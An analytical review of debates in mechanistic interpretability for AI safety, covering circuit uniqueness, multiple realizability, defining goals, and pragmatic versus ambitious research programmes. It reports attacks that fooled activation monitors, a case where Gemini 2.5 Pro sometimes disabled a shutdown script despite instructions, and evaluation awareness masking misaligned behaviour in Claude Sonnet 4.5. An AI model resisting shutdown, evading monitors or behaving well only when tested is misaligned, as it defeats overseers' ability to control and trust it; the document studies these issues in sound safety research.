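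Their figures leave doubt about whether these mechanisms are independent. Each circuit works with the rest of the model switched off, which never happens in ordinary use. When they removed only the first circuit's connections, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place. So either the second circuit depends on the few connections it shares with the first, or it doesn't work while the rest of the model is active.

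Yavuz also tested whether small groups of neurons were unique. The interpretability company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz looked for similar effects in three smaller models, with questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to get from the film to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to his father's killer, Scar.

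For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from the easier question of who the main character is. Across the three models, this made the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. Patching random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer.

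These alternatives were more common when the right answer had a small lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where its logit was less than 4 above the intermediate answer's, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results. Many different small pushes can reverse a small lead, so the number of ways to change an answer depends partly on the size of the lead and isn't a count of the mechanisms the model uses.

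Step 3 is false if it means that current tests can identify the one circuit behind a behaviour. But the argument needs only a description accurate enough to predict untested behaviour. Several such descriptions are harmless if they all make the same predictions. If uniqueness does matter, choosing the smallest circuit won't guarantee it, as Méloux and colleagues warn. A stricter standard would require researchers to justify what they leave out of an explanation.

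Safety researchers want to understand a model's structure so that they can predict its behaviour in situations they have not tested. They cannot do this reliably when two candidate circuits give the same predictions on every test but different predictions elsewhere. They can reduce this problem by looking for inputs on which the circuits' predictions differ and running the model on those.

### Multiple realizability as a limit on safety work

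Some safety researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion, which applies to effects as well as structure:

1. A model can produce the same behaviour through many different activations and pathways.
2. Safety methods based on a model's internals rely on finding the particular ones responsible.
3. So a model can keep a dangerous behaviour while these methods fail to detect or remove it.

To support step 1, they cite self-repair and attacks that repeatedly made a model's activations look harmless to monitors while the model still produced harmful output. They expect the problem to grow as models get larger.

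The attacks show what a model can do when someone searches for activations that fool a monitor. They don't show that it would produce such activations without such a search, though training a model against a monitor might have a similar effect. The monitors checked the activations for signs of harm but didn't trace how the model produced its output. An attack through the input changes the activations but not the weights, so the harmful output must still come from the same matrices. An account of how those matrices produce it might still work where a monitor fails, although the attacks don't test this.

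Multiple realizability doesn't make structure uninformative either. McGrath and Russin argued that studying one realizer of a function can reveal how it works even if others are possible. If a model has backups for a mechanism, researchers can look for them. For example, the copy-suppression rule accounted for part of the self-repair in GPT-2 Small.

The objection is much stronger against the claim that a model has no dangerous mechanism, because finding and disabling one circuit doesn't rule out others. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, one participant estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform no better than GPT-3.5. If so, even an explanation capturing 90% might cover only harmless abilities.

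Another participant thought that the differences that matter for safety are concentrated in a few places, so researchers might explain those well without having to explain nearly everything. But they accepted that ruling out every deceptive feature would take an explanation that was something like 99.9% complete. By comparison, the copy-suppression rule captured 76.9% of a single head's direct effect.

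### The same dispute about goals

Many worries about alignment concern models with goals their developers didn't intend. Researchers disagree about whether to define goals by behaviour or by internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems with both approaches.

On one behavioural definition, a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its actions by assuming it pursues that goal. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze has the goal of reaching it, while one that wanders at random doesn't. But suppose a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls in the mouse whichever path it takes. Every path then works equally well, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the black hole.

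More generally, the mouse's behaviour fits many goals. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. More tests could rule out some of these, but we can always divide a goal more finely. Adding a second mouse also makes prediction harder, because what each mouse should do may depend on what it expects the other to do. The calculations soon become unmanageable.

The mechanistic alternative is to train a classifier to recognise goals from a model's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems, or even one system, could pursue the same goal using different algorithms. They also think a goal can depend on the outside world. For example, a mouse might be looking for cheese even if it is aware only of searching for something yellow.

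Rajcic and Søgaard tested the mechanistic approach by training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. They then used a classifier to predict from a network's raw weights which task the network had learned, and it did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't directly encode goals.

That inference is too strong. A network's weights determine how it classifies any example, so running it on examples from both tasks would probably show which task it had learned. The experiment shows only that this kind of classifier couldn't interpret the weights. A single weight means little by itself, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, so a structural description has to follow the computation that the weights carry out together.

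Following the computation could also help when the mouse's behaviour fits more than one goal. If a researcher changed the mouse's internal representation of the colour it was looking for from yellow to red, and the mouse then went after red objects, it was searching by colour. People could still disagree about whether to call its goal "cheese", but they could better predict what it would do in a maze with a yellow ball.

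Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations. This avoids having to define goals, but simulations cover only some of the situations an agent could face. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that people may come to use AI agents in ways that today's simulations don't include.

### The pragmatic programme

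If neither kind of description is always enough, researchers can choose whichever suits the task. Williams and colleagues' explanatory pluralism supports this in principle, and an interpretability team at Google DeepMind has adopted a version of it. Nanda (2025) explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, partly because progress was disappointing. It now chooses a goal that matters for safety, then looks for a "proxy task", a measurable problem on which success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning.

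*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when a message warned that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority, rather than self-preservation. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not go on to describe any of the model's components.

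Stopping there was sensible because the two explanations predicted different responses to the new prompt. The team's main example, evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, is less settled. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate of such behaviour rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple steering.

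The DeepMind team takes the result to mean that the model had been deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass, though the steering might also have removed some general caution. Steering was enough to show that the original score was unreliable, but finding out what the new score means may require tracing how the model uses the direction.

The team's work on sparse autoencoders shows why it wants proxy tasks. It spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders and says it learned little from making them reconstruct activations more accurately. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

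A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more broadly that if researchers judge every method against simpler ones that ignore a model's internals, they will keep the methods that score well, whether or not those methods produced any understanding.

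The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding, for example by requiring a prediction that could turn out to be false. The team also accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a task in mind, but thinks too many already do, because that kind of work is more appealing.

### The ambitious programme

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. Gao compares this to using a debugger, which can expose wrong assumptions that the programmer didn't know about. Printing a few values each time a program runs, by contrast, gives little information per experiment and can be misleading. Gao also thinks that someone who knows why an alignment method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different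 from current ones.

Much of this optimism comes from models designed to be easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes training models with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Gao reports that about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a simple behaviour in such a model. The original circuit for the task with John and Mary had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not explain the MLP layers.

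Making a model's weights sparser also makes it less capable, and *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls weight-sparse models "very expensive to train". OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the work as "a very ambitious bet" that is still a long way from explaining the company's most powerful models.

In 2026, other researchers extended the approach in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, which tests whether people can understand single weights across all of a model's training text instead of on one task at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an ordinary model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features, and they used the neurons to trace circuits directly.

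A readable circuit can still misrepresent the model it came from. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the main results on sparse models and compares the circuits with the full models. An important attention pattern in the full model can be missing from the circuit, and a component can play a different role in the circuit than in the full model.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a related problem with a tool for tracing circuits in ordinary models. In a toy model whose true circuit the researchers knew, the tool rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones. This description matched the model's behaviour but got the steps wrong. Structural explanations are supposed to help auditors predict what happens on new inputs, and an auditor who relied on this one could lose that advantage.

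Gao accepts that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, and sees this as a way to measure progress. A commenter on the essay doubted that the goal is attainable, because no person can hold all the details of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter had once hoped for good arguments that fall short of proof, but thought that even these are difficult because of self-repair and attention heads that lower the probability of the right answer.

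*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that the pragmatic and ambitious programmes each get something important right and miss something. The two programmes have a lot in common. The DeepMind team would welcome a complicated method that beat simple ones on a task that matters, and Gao also wants measurable progress. They disagree mainly about how much to invest now in methods that can't yet beat simpler ones on such tasks. The DeepMind team's case relies partly on the possibility that very capable AI will arrive fairly soon and resemble today's models. If it takes longer or works very differently, there is more reason to invest in Gao's programme.

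### The sceptics

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think researchers should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could describe what the weights do, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation also leaves out the rare cases where simple rules fail, which are often the dangerous ones.

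Hendrycks and Hiscott also list findings that didn't last. For example, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons for traits such as honesty and uses those patterns to monitor or change a model.

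A model's size is a good reason to doubt that a paragraph could explain the whole model, but an explanation of one behaviour can leave out most of the weights. The description in the BERT example covers what activates a neuron but not how the neuron computes its response.

The sceptics' point about rare cases is harder to answer, but it also applies to their alternative, because a single direction for honesty compresses a model far more than a circuit does. In Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing experiments, steering models towards honesty made them confess to things they had not been trained to do. Like the sceptics, Kästner and Crook want to understand a system as a whole, but they would do so by studying its parts.
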